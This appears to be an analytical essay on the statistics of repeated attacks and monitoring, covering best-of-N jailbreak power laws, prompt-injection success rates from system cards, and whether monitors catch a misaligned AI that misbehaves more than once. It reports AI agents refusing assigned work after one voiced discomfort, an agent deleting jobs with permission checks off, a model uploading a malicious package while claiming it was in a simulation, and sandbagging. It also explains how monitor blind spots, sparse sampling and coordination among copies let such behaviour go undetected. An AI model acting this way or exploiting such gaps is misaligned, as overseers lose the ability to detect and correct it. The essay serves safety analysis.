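### Why the average follows a power law

Two teams found that the share of targets still unbroken after k attempts follows a power law, falling roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is a constant. One team studied mathematics problems, where a success is a correct answer, and the other studied harmful requests to models such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini.

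The share of unbroken targets falls much more slowly under a power law than under the formula for independent attempts. If 60% of targets are unbroken after 10 attempts and b is 0.3, then 30% are unbroken after 100 attempts and 15% after 1,000. If p were 5% for every target, 60% would also be unbroken after 10 attempts, but only 0.6% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined each target separately in the two teams' data. The chance that all attempts had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, as the formula predicts, and followed a power law only when averaged across targets.

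It comes from targets with very small success rates. After k attempts, an attacker has probably broken most targets whose p is well above 1/k and few of those whose p is well below it. The share still unbroken is therefore close to the share with p below 1/k. After 100 attempts, the unbroken targets are mostly those with p below about 1%, and after 10,000 attempts, those with p below about 0.01%. If the share of targets below a given p halves each time p becomes ten times smaller, then the share unbroken halves each time the number of attempts becomes ten times larger. This is a power law with b = 0.3.

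Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. For large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of targets near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the converse holds too. The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception, with average success rising faster than any power law. It had no such group of very resistant targets, and the attack succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed.

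### Forecasting many attempts from few

A tester who can run only 100 attempts per target may want to predict the success rate for 1,000. Measuring each target's success rate, applying the formula to each one, and averaging the results can underestimate it. If an attempt against a target has a 1 in 500 chance of success, there is an 82% chance that all 100 attempts will fail. The tester would then record the target's rate as zero and predict that no number of attempts would succeed, although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

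Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a beta distribution, the kind used earlier for the five monitors, to all the targets' results at once. The fit estimates how many targets have small rates that 100 attempts are too few to reveal. To forecast N attempts from n, they use

share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)ᵅ

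where α is the first parameter of the fitted distribution and plays the part of b in the power law. They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two automated judges of success. Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100, the beta method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average and the obvious method by 12.0. In one case the true rate was 93%, the beta forecast was 89% and the obvious method gave 77%.

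Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that is more successful than another on a single attempt can be less successful over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but overtook it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. Developers who rank attacks by single attempts can therefore focus on the wrong threat.

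In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the average follows a power law. In tests on 400 harmful requests, the exponent b varied with the number of attempts. For one small Qwen model, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli's model gives success rates across targets a roughly log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant targets than a beta distribution. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 attempts and tested it at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, its forecasts of the share unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method.

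If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate how likely a very persistent attacker is to succeed. The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from attacks that vary the request at random, so the result may not hold for larger models or more deliberate attackers.

Some curves turn from a power law into an exponential after many attempts. Biroli argues that this happens because the test is small. With 400 requests, eventually only the hardest one is left, and the average then follows that request's exponential curve. A larger collection would contain harder requests and delay the change.

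### Mistakes by the judge add up too

An automated judge usually decides whether an attempt succeeded, and its false positives accumulate over attempts. If it counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, it will record at least one success on 63% of perfectly safe targets within 100 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each with identical wording. When they sent each request once, none of the judging methods found a success. Over 100 responses, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while a language model given detailed instructions counted a success on half. Some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant to the request. Even the lower figure shows that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

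Biroli had people check some of the judges' verdicts on one model's responses. They found real harm in only 14% of the responses the main judge had flagged, but in 79% of those a stricter judge had flagged. By the stricter judge's labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a success. The absolute success rates in such studies can therefore be far too high, although Biroli's forecasting method worked with either judge.

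### Published rates by number of attempts

Few developers publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents that four developers had issued by spring 2026, and only Anthropic's gave such rates. These figures appear in system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of new models. Most concern prompt injection in the narrower sense of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail.

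The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and the last three rows from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt:

| Model | 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
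|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer test | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, newer test | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer test | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The gap is widest for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, where independent attempts would have broken more than 99% of targets but the test broke only 63%. A beta distribution fitted to the success rates at 1 and 10 attempts would also overestimate success at 100, predicting about 85%. Biroli found that beta forecasts underestimated success. This difference may be because Biroli's attacks could keep producing new variations, while the Opus 4.5 test drew on a fixed pool of attacks, which may have contained nothing that worked on some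 targets.

The small gaps at the bottom of the table are not good evidence of independence. When all the rates are low, even most of the weak targets remain unbroken after 15 attempts, so the success rate grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts whether or not some targets are weaker than others. For Fable 5.1, the single-attempt rate is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Rounding can also distort the comparison when rates are as low as 0.2%.

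Most of these figures measure a model's own resistance rather than a monitor's. The security company Gray Swan built the tests from attacks submitted to public competitions, selecting those that had worked on several models. Successive attempts therefore use different texts, but they aren't adapted to the results of earlier attempts. In the first test of Opus 5, the Claude models had no additional safeguards. In the newer test, they had Anthropic's standard classifiers for dangerous requests, which can pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but no protection specific to prompt injection. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the GPT-5.6 Sol figure could reflect those safeguards as well as the model's own resistance.

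The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the test. For Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 states that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported.

### What a monitor adds against a persistent attacker

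None of these results is a curve for a monitor alone, showing how often it misses at least one of k attacks. The closest evidence comes from tests that Gray Swan ran with and without Anthropic's probes for planted instructions. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The models could reason at length before acting:

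| Model | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 7.03% | 23 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 2.09% | 15 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |

The probes cut successful attempts by 70% to 85%, but they cut the number of broken scenarios by only 35% to 59%. Quoting only the first figure overstates how much the probes help against an attacker who can try 200 times. The exact numbers are uncertain. In the earlier of the two system cards, Claude Mythos 5 had 11 broken scenarios with probes and 8 without, a difference probably due to chance. Opus 5 without probes had only 13 broken scenarios in that card, compared with 27 in the later one. In the later test, classifiers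 redirected some requests to the less resistant Opus 4.8, which may account for part of the increase.

The Opus 4.8 results give a hint about whether a probe's misses are independent across attempts. Without probes, the attacker had about 562 successes in 23 scenarios, an average of 24 each. If the attacks were similar in both runs, the probes let through about 30% of those that would have worked. In a scenario with 24 working attacks, a probe that missed each one independently 30% of the time would almost certainly miss at least one. Yet the attacker broke eight fewer scenarios with the probes on. Perhaps the probes reliably caught the attacks in those scenarios, or perhaps those scenarios had only one or two working attacks even without probes. We would need the number of successes in each scenario to distinguish these explanations.

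In older results, safeguards helped even less against many attempts. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports a test in which agents operated a computer through its screen. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but an attacker given 200 attempts broke 13 of 14 scenarios with safeguards and 12 without. Opus 4.5, tested without extended reasoning, did better. Safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 0.71% to 0.32%, and the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from four to two.

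Combining probes with the classifier that checks an agent's actions gives the best results. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but only one of 1,290 did with both layers on. None succeeded against Opus 5. Anthropic states in its card that the two layers "fail independently", but it doesn't give each layer's miss rate on these attacks, so readers can't check the claim.

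### Attackers who learn from refusals

An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so p rises as the attempts go on. If pⱼ is the chance of success on attempt j, given that all earlier ones failed, the formula becomes

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by one percentage point. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 43%, compared with 10% if the chance stays at 1% for every attempt. Learning can therefore outweigh the defender's benefit from differences between targets.

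There are few good measurements of how fast attackers learn. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo broke GPT-5.2's safeguards 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several turns, where an attacker can react to the model's replies. The difference may be due as much to the kind of attack as to learning. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, an attacker who could refine its attacks over 200 attempts succeeded in 10% of coding scenarios, compared with 0.3% for a single attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 0.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would have succeeded in 45% of scenarios, so in that test differences between scenarios lowered the success rate more than any learning raised it.

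The same card warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably succeed more often than the published rates suggest. Feng's and Biroli's forecasts don't cover such attackers, since both assume that p stays fixed for each target.

### Limits on attempts

Developers can also reduce k, by limiting how often someone may send requests or by banning accounts after an alarm. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

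p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a p of 1% and a d of 10%, an attacker gets about nine attempts on average and succeeds 9% of the time. Without bans, the attacker would succeed eventually. But someone who can open ten accounts, one after another, would succeed 62% of the time, so the protection that bans give depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

Bans do much less for weak targets, because an attacker often succeeds before an alarm leads to a ban. When a target's p is 41%, an attacker with a single account still succeeds 87% of the time under the same policy.

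Anthropic describes its tests with 200 attempts as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many attempts a real attacker gets. The number probably varies a lot between kinds of attack. A developer can close the account of someone who types requests into a chatbot. Someone who plants instructions on a web page has no such account, and every agent that reads the page gives them another attempt. But they may never see how the agents responded, which makes it harder to learn from failed attempts.

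### Average risk and weak spots

Differences between targets lower the average success rate because the attacker wastes attempts on targets that are already broken or that almost never break. An attacker who can choose targets avoids this waste. In the example with 10 weak and 90 strong targets, the formula with the average p gives a 10% chance of success within two attempts, but an attacker who knows which targets are weak has a 65% chance.

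The published tests show the same concentration. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when agents operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of the time in coding, and 0.0% when they used other tools. Gray Swan tested Opus 5 on 14 computer scenarios, and attacks succeeded 15 times in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread independently across scenarios, about nine scenarios would have been broken. Probes reduced the successes from 15 to 7, but one scenario was still broken, so the probes didn't reduce the number of scenarios an attacker could break with 200 attempts at each.

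An average success rate can therefore be a poor description of every target. In the coding test, 2.09% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded with probes on. In 25 of the 40 scenarios, none of the 5,000 attempts succeeded, while in the other 15, about one in 18 did. Correlation between attempts made the average scenario safer than the formula predicts, but it concentrated nearly all of the risk in those 15.

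## Repeated misbehaviour when one detection is enough

People who catch an AI system misbehaving inside a company can shut it down, retrain it and undo much of the damage, so the more often it misbehaves, the more likely they are to stop it.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 used an informal version of this argument. People had used earlier Claude models so widely that Anthropic would have expected warning signs if any had consistently pursued harmful goals. Anthropic acknowledged one exception, a model that decides it can't risk detection and so does nothing, or does only what will stay unnoticed for months. It considered this very unlikely at the time.

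### Why a model would attack more than once

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) made the argument more precise for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily itself but released to only a few customers. Anthropic argued that if the model attempted any attack, such as planting a security hole in code or corrupting a later model's training data, it would probably attempt several, because for the most common risks its decisions on separate opportunities are "roughly independent".

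Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(exactly one attack) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is largest when p is 1/n, so even a model that wanted to attack exactly once could do no better than (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it instead attacks never or at least twice is

P(never or at least twice) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

For three opportunities this is 5/9, or 56%, and it approaches about 63% as the number of opportunities grows. Anthropic's footnote omits the leading "1 −" from this formula, but its values (about 63%, and over 55% for three opportunities) are correct.

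The result is weaker than the claim it supports, because "never" accounts for much of the 63%. With many opportunities and p at 1/n, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks more often 26% of the time. If it attacks at all, a single attack is therefore more likely than several. Whether an attack is likely to have company depends on how many attacks the model would make on average:

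| Average number of attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

Anthropic correctly adds that a model is unlikely to hit the ideal value of p, which makes exactly one attack even less likely. But a model whose p is too low will rarely attack, and when it does, it will nearly always attack only once, so repetition won't help the monitors.

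### When decisions to attack are linked

Copies of one model share the same weights and often get similar tasks, so their decisions may well be correlated. This correlation can strengthen Anthropic's argument. For example, if copies have 1,000 opportunities to attack, with an average attack probability of 0.1%, and decide independently, there is a 37% chance of exactly one attack. The average is the same if there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy attack 1% of the time, and it otherwise never attacks. But a flawed model makes about ten attacks, and the overall chance of exactly one is below 0.01%.

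Real misbehaviour seems to cluster. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, according to a security blog's reading of Anthropic's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models took 19 harmful actions against real targets on the internet, all in ten runs. If the actions had been spread randomly across the runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one. Differences between the models may explain part of the clustering, since 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5.

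Agents can also influence each other directly. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), describes Claude agents that shared a notebook while searching for training data likely to cause misbehaviour. One agent wrote there that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused the task too. A supervisor found out three days later because the work was going slowly. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the risk of such spread will grow as companies let AI systems keep more memory between tasks.

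The main threat to the argument is negative correlation, in which one attack makes the next less likely. A copy could cause this by telling every other copy, through a shared notebook, that the job is done. Anthropic excludes attacks that discourage further ones by changing the model's weights or prompts. It also acknowledges that its safeguards would work less well if someone had planted instructions for coordinating in the training data. The argument therefore doesn't require attempts to be independent, but it does require that copies can't coordinate to ensure only one attack occurs.

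### From several attempts to one detection

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, turned the argument into a chain of four steps, under the heading of Claim 5.1:

1. A model that acts harmfully will probably do so several times.
2. Many of those acts will probably happen where monitors are running.
3. The monitors will then probably detect at least one.
4. After a detection, Anthropic will probably prevent or limit the catastrophic harm.

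Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps holding, so we can multiply the probabilities. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a 66% chance of holding.

Claim 5.1 covers only reversible threats from Anthropic's internal use of its models. The restriction to reversible threats matters because a monitor that catches 80% of harmful acts has a 20% chance of missing the first one, and catching a later one can't undo permanent damage from the first. The claim also leaves out diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly does worse work than it could across many tasks.

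The binomial calculation supports only the first step. The third step separately assumes that missing one act doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss the next. This assumption could fail even if the model decides independently each time whether to attack. If it uses the same method in every attack, a monitor that misses one attack is more likely to miss the others.

Consider again the monitor that catches 80% of harmful acts on average. If its misses are independent, the chance that ten attempts all escape detection is about one in ten million. Now suppose 10% of the strategies the AI might use fall in a blind spot, where the monitor misses every attempt, and the AI picks one strategy at random and keeps it. To average 80%, the monitor must catch 89% of attempts that use the other strategies.

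| Attempts | All missed, if misses are independent | All missed, with a 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

After three attempts, the AI has either been caught or found a strategy it can keep using undetected. Ten attempts give the monitor only the same chance of catching the AI as 1.4 independent attempts would. A developer who tests each strategy once will measure an 80% detection rate in both cases, and so can't tell from the average which column applies.

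A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to get harmful acts past Anthropic's own monitor. The monitor caught most uses of seven or eight of ten medium-effort strategies, but it caught the best strategy about 0% of the time. Counting strategies rather than individual transcripts (records of an agent's work) makes these results much more useful here than an average over all attempts.

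Anthropic answers that Mythos Preview probably doesn't know where the gaps are. When Anthropic asked the model to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, it didn't name the known ones. Anthropic therefore compares the gaps to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall", meaning a lower share of harmful acts caught. That comparison is reasonable if the model's acts fall inside and outside the gaps roughly at random. But a model whose normal work lies entirely inside a gap can evade the monitor every time without knowing about the gap.

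### Common causes that hide every attempt

A monitor is much more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour if the gaps in its coverage are random than if they are systematic. Suppose a monitor reads half of a company's AI transcripts. If it picks them at random, the chance that it reads none of ten harmful ones is about one in 1,000. If it reads everything from half of the company's teams, and the AI works for only one team, the chance is one in two.

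Some of Anthropic's monitoring uses random samples, though often small ones. According to the security blog's list of rates from the August report, the monitors read every output with extended reasoning in the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools and 0.02% of everything else. At 0.2%, the chance of checking at least one of ten harmful acts is 2%, and it would take about 1,150 acts to reach 90%. According to the blog, all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The actual rate may be even lower, because according to the April document, the monitors didn't cover most evaluations at all.

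The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

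This incident concerned possible misuse by people, not misbehaviour by an AI, but the effect on repeated attempts is the same. No classifier would have checked requests for forbidden help on those platforms, however many times someone asked. If there is a 1% chance that a setting has switched off a monitor for all of an AI's work, the chance that the monitor misses every attempt is at least 1%, however many attempts the AI makes. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

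A single instruction can also leave a whole group of agents unmonitored. The security blog describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no transcript to confirm this.

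The text a model writes can also be a common cause. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation.

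Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcripts. The ones that read the model's reasoning caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed this one, because they too accepted the model's explanation that the environment was simulated. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a monitor that accepts such an explanation early may accept it at every later step, however many harmful acts the model commits. New monitors that block actions in real time did reliably catch the behaviour.

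### Running the same monitor again

A monitor shown the same transcript several times will usually give the same verdict, because its evidence and training are the same each time, so repeated checks are unlikely to catch much more. As described earlier, GPT-4.1's repeated answers were often consistent and wrong.

Rerunning removes only the misses that happen by chance. If a monitor has a 50% chance of missing an act each time, all four of four runs will miss it about 6% of the time. If the act is in a blind spot, every run will miss it. In the example above, one run of the monitor has a 20% chance of missing a single act. Unlimited reruns could reduce this to 10% if all the misses outside the blind spot were random, and would leave it at 20% if none were. Each rerun also gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm.

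Rerunning the same cases also adds little to a test's effective sample size, as with the repeated prompt-injection scenarios earlier. In one of Anthropic's tests, the monitor judged 20 hard cases three times each and caught 87%, but those 60 verdicts may provide little more evidence than one verdict per case would.

Changing what the monitor reads helps more. In the same test, the detection rate fell from 87% to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the harmful part, and to 32% when it also added 200,000 after it. In practice, Anthropic runs the monitor at many points along a transcript, so some runs should see a harmful act soon after it happens. These runs are more useful than repeats of one reading because the amount of text around the act varies between them.

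Changing the monitor helps only if the new version can detect what the old one couldn't. Anthropic had replaced a monitor that gave its verdict immediately with one that reasons first. The new version caught 7.5 of 10 medium-effort strategies most of the time, up from 5, but both versions caught METR's best strategy about 0% of the time.

### What can end a run of misses

The argument from repetition is much stronger if the AI varies its methods. In the blind-spot example, an AI that picked two strategies at random and used each five times would escape detection 1% of the time, compared with 10% if it used one strategy all ten times. With five strategies used twice each, it would escape about 0.002% of the time. An AI that doesn't know which acts the monitor misses may vary its methods because its tasks differ, but one that knows the blind spot will stay in it and escape every time.

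Random audits can catch acts in a monitor's blind spot because the transcripts are selected without using the monitor's verdict. If reviewers check 1% of transcripts at random and always recognize a harmful act, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 harmful acts. That would cut the AI's chance of escape in the example from 10% to 3.7%. The roughly 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's researchers read from its internal monitoring don't have this benefit, because the monitors select them. However, when Anthropic checked its training monitors and automated behaviour tests, it selected a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. It didn't find many important misses.

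Stored transcripts give developers another chance to find what their monitors missed. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological-weapon classifiers, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have flagged, and could do this check only because it still had the conversations.

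Stored transcripts let Anthropic find the cybersecurity incidents afterwards, but its first search was too narrow. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

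A search for web addresses is useful partly because a model's claim to be in a simulation doesn't affect the results. The second stage used Claude, which could in principle make the same mistake as the original model, but it did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

Anthropic's own monitors did not prompt the first search. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress notes that the earliest incident known at that point had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cites the episode as evidence against Anthropic's assumption that it would notice widespread misbehaviour. The four incidents comprised seven runs, and in four of these, all of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target. There were therefore several attempts, as the first step of Anthropic's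 chain predicts, but the second step seems to have failed because the monitors largely didn't cover the tests.

### After the first alarm

An alarm helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that discards 95% of the first stage's alarms and passes the most worrying transcripts to researchers. To test it, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them.

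Catching four of the five transcripts is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The test also doesn't show whether the second stage missed the fifth transcript by chance or would miss every transcript like it. This difference matters for repeated attempts, and inserting several variants of the missed transcript on different days would help to determine which is true. Anthropic also regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring how many harmful transcripts the new filters discard.

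Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. If so, it would probably discard similar incidents however often they happened, so the second stage can be a shared cause of misses.

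The first detection also has to look serious, because developers might not act on a single ambiguous alarm. thezvi doubts the argument partly because dangerous misbehaviour might resemble the kinds that developers already detect and tolerate. Anthropic writes that it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident.

When staff do investigate a detection, they can search for similar acts, reverse the damage and add monitors for the method they have found, which removes a blind spot for later attempts. This is the best reason to think that one detection could be enough. However, Anthropic hasn't evaluated how well these investigations work, and it expects them to be less reliable for subtle misbehaviour than for blatant cases. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their outside review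 for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so it doesn't separately test the monitors or the investigations.

### The same correlation, with opposite effects

Correlation between attempts, which makes an outside attacker less likely to succeed, makes a misbehaving AI more likely to escape. The table applies the same monitor, which catches 80% of attempts on average, to ten attempts of each kind:

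| How the monitor's misses are related | Misbehaving AI escapes if all ten are missed | Outside attacker succeeds if at least one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 10% of strategies always missed | 10% | 72% |
| Same verdict on all ten attempts | 20% | 20% |
| Who benefits from the correlation | The AI | The defender |

A developer who assumes that monitor failures are independent will therefore somewhat overestimate the danger from the outside attacker, but could underestimate the danger from the misbehaving AI by a factor of a million.

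## What layered defences are worth and what a safety case can claim

Correlated misses make a second layer worth less than multiplication suggests, but they rarely make it worthless. The second layer can help only with the harmful cases that get past the first. If p₁ is the first layer's miss rate, then

gain from the second layer = p₁ × (1 − P(second misses | first misses))

where the last term is the second layer's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed. The gain is zero only if the second layer misses all of those cases too.

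Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a developer wants to add a second one. One candidate is similar in design and also misses 10% of harmful actions, including 70% of those the first monitor misses. The other is crude but works differently. It misses half of all harmful actions, including half of those the first monitor misses.

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Its miss rate on the first monitor's misses | Gain | Joint miss rate |
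|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 10% | 70% | 3 points | 7% |
| Weak but different | 50% | 50% | 5 points | 5% |

Multiplying the miss rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1% for the first pair and 5% for the second, so a developer who relied on multiplication would choose the first pair, which is actually worse.

False alarms can cancel the weak monitor's advantage. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are harmful, and the strong monitor flags 0.5% of the harmless ones while the weak one flags 5%. The weak monitor then adds 20 more catches than the strong one, but also about 45,000 more false alarms. Similarity also matters less when the new monitor is clearly better than the old one. If the old monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the new one misses only 4%, the new one must catch at least 60% of the old one's misses, because at most 4% of harmful actions can get past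 both.

*Defense in Depth* (2019), an analysis of layered defences against attackers, measures overlap with a dependence factor f, which is above 1 when layers tend to fail together. For two of the language-model judges in Yang's study of agent actions, f was about 4.7. *Defense in Depth* keeps f constant as layers are added, which simplifies the mathematics but understates how often large stacks fail. In the earlier example of five monitors with a φ of 0.4, the first pair has an f of 4.6. Using that value for every added monitor gives a joint miss rate of 0.45%, but the true rate is 1.5%.

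### Ten techniques that may share their failures

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to the methods developers use to train AI systems to behave well. It compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the single technique is better. Even if there is only a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, they all fail together at least 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

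To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai considered seven of them and seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be well-behaved.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
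- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training generalizes in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Rewards answers that an AI prefers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 6 |
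| Debate | Has two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques fit most easily into current training methods, and they share five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also cite an experiment in which three standard training techniques, used together, could not remove a planted backdoor that made a model misbehave when a trigger appeared in its input.

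The comparison can help find common causes, but it can't provide a joint failure rate. A condition counts if it gives a technique any non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a condition and still rarely fail together. Some of the entries are also doubtful. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both, which would raise its total from two to four. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory.

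They leave monitoring out, though they consider it a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training. They also argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated, even if those techniques fail more often. The weak monitor above is an example of how this can be right. Jha's panels of monitors, chosen only for low agreement, are an example of taking the advice too far.

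### An adversary who makes failures coincide

Critics object that such correlations mean little against an intelligent adversary, who can search for one input that gets past every layer and so make normally unrelated failures happen together. A capable AI system that wanted to evade its safeguards could do the same.

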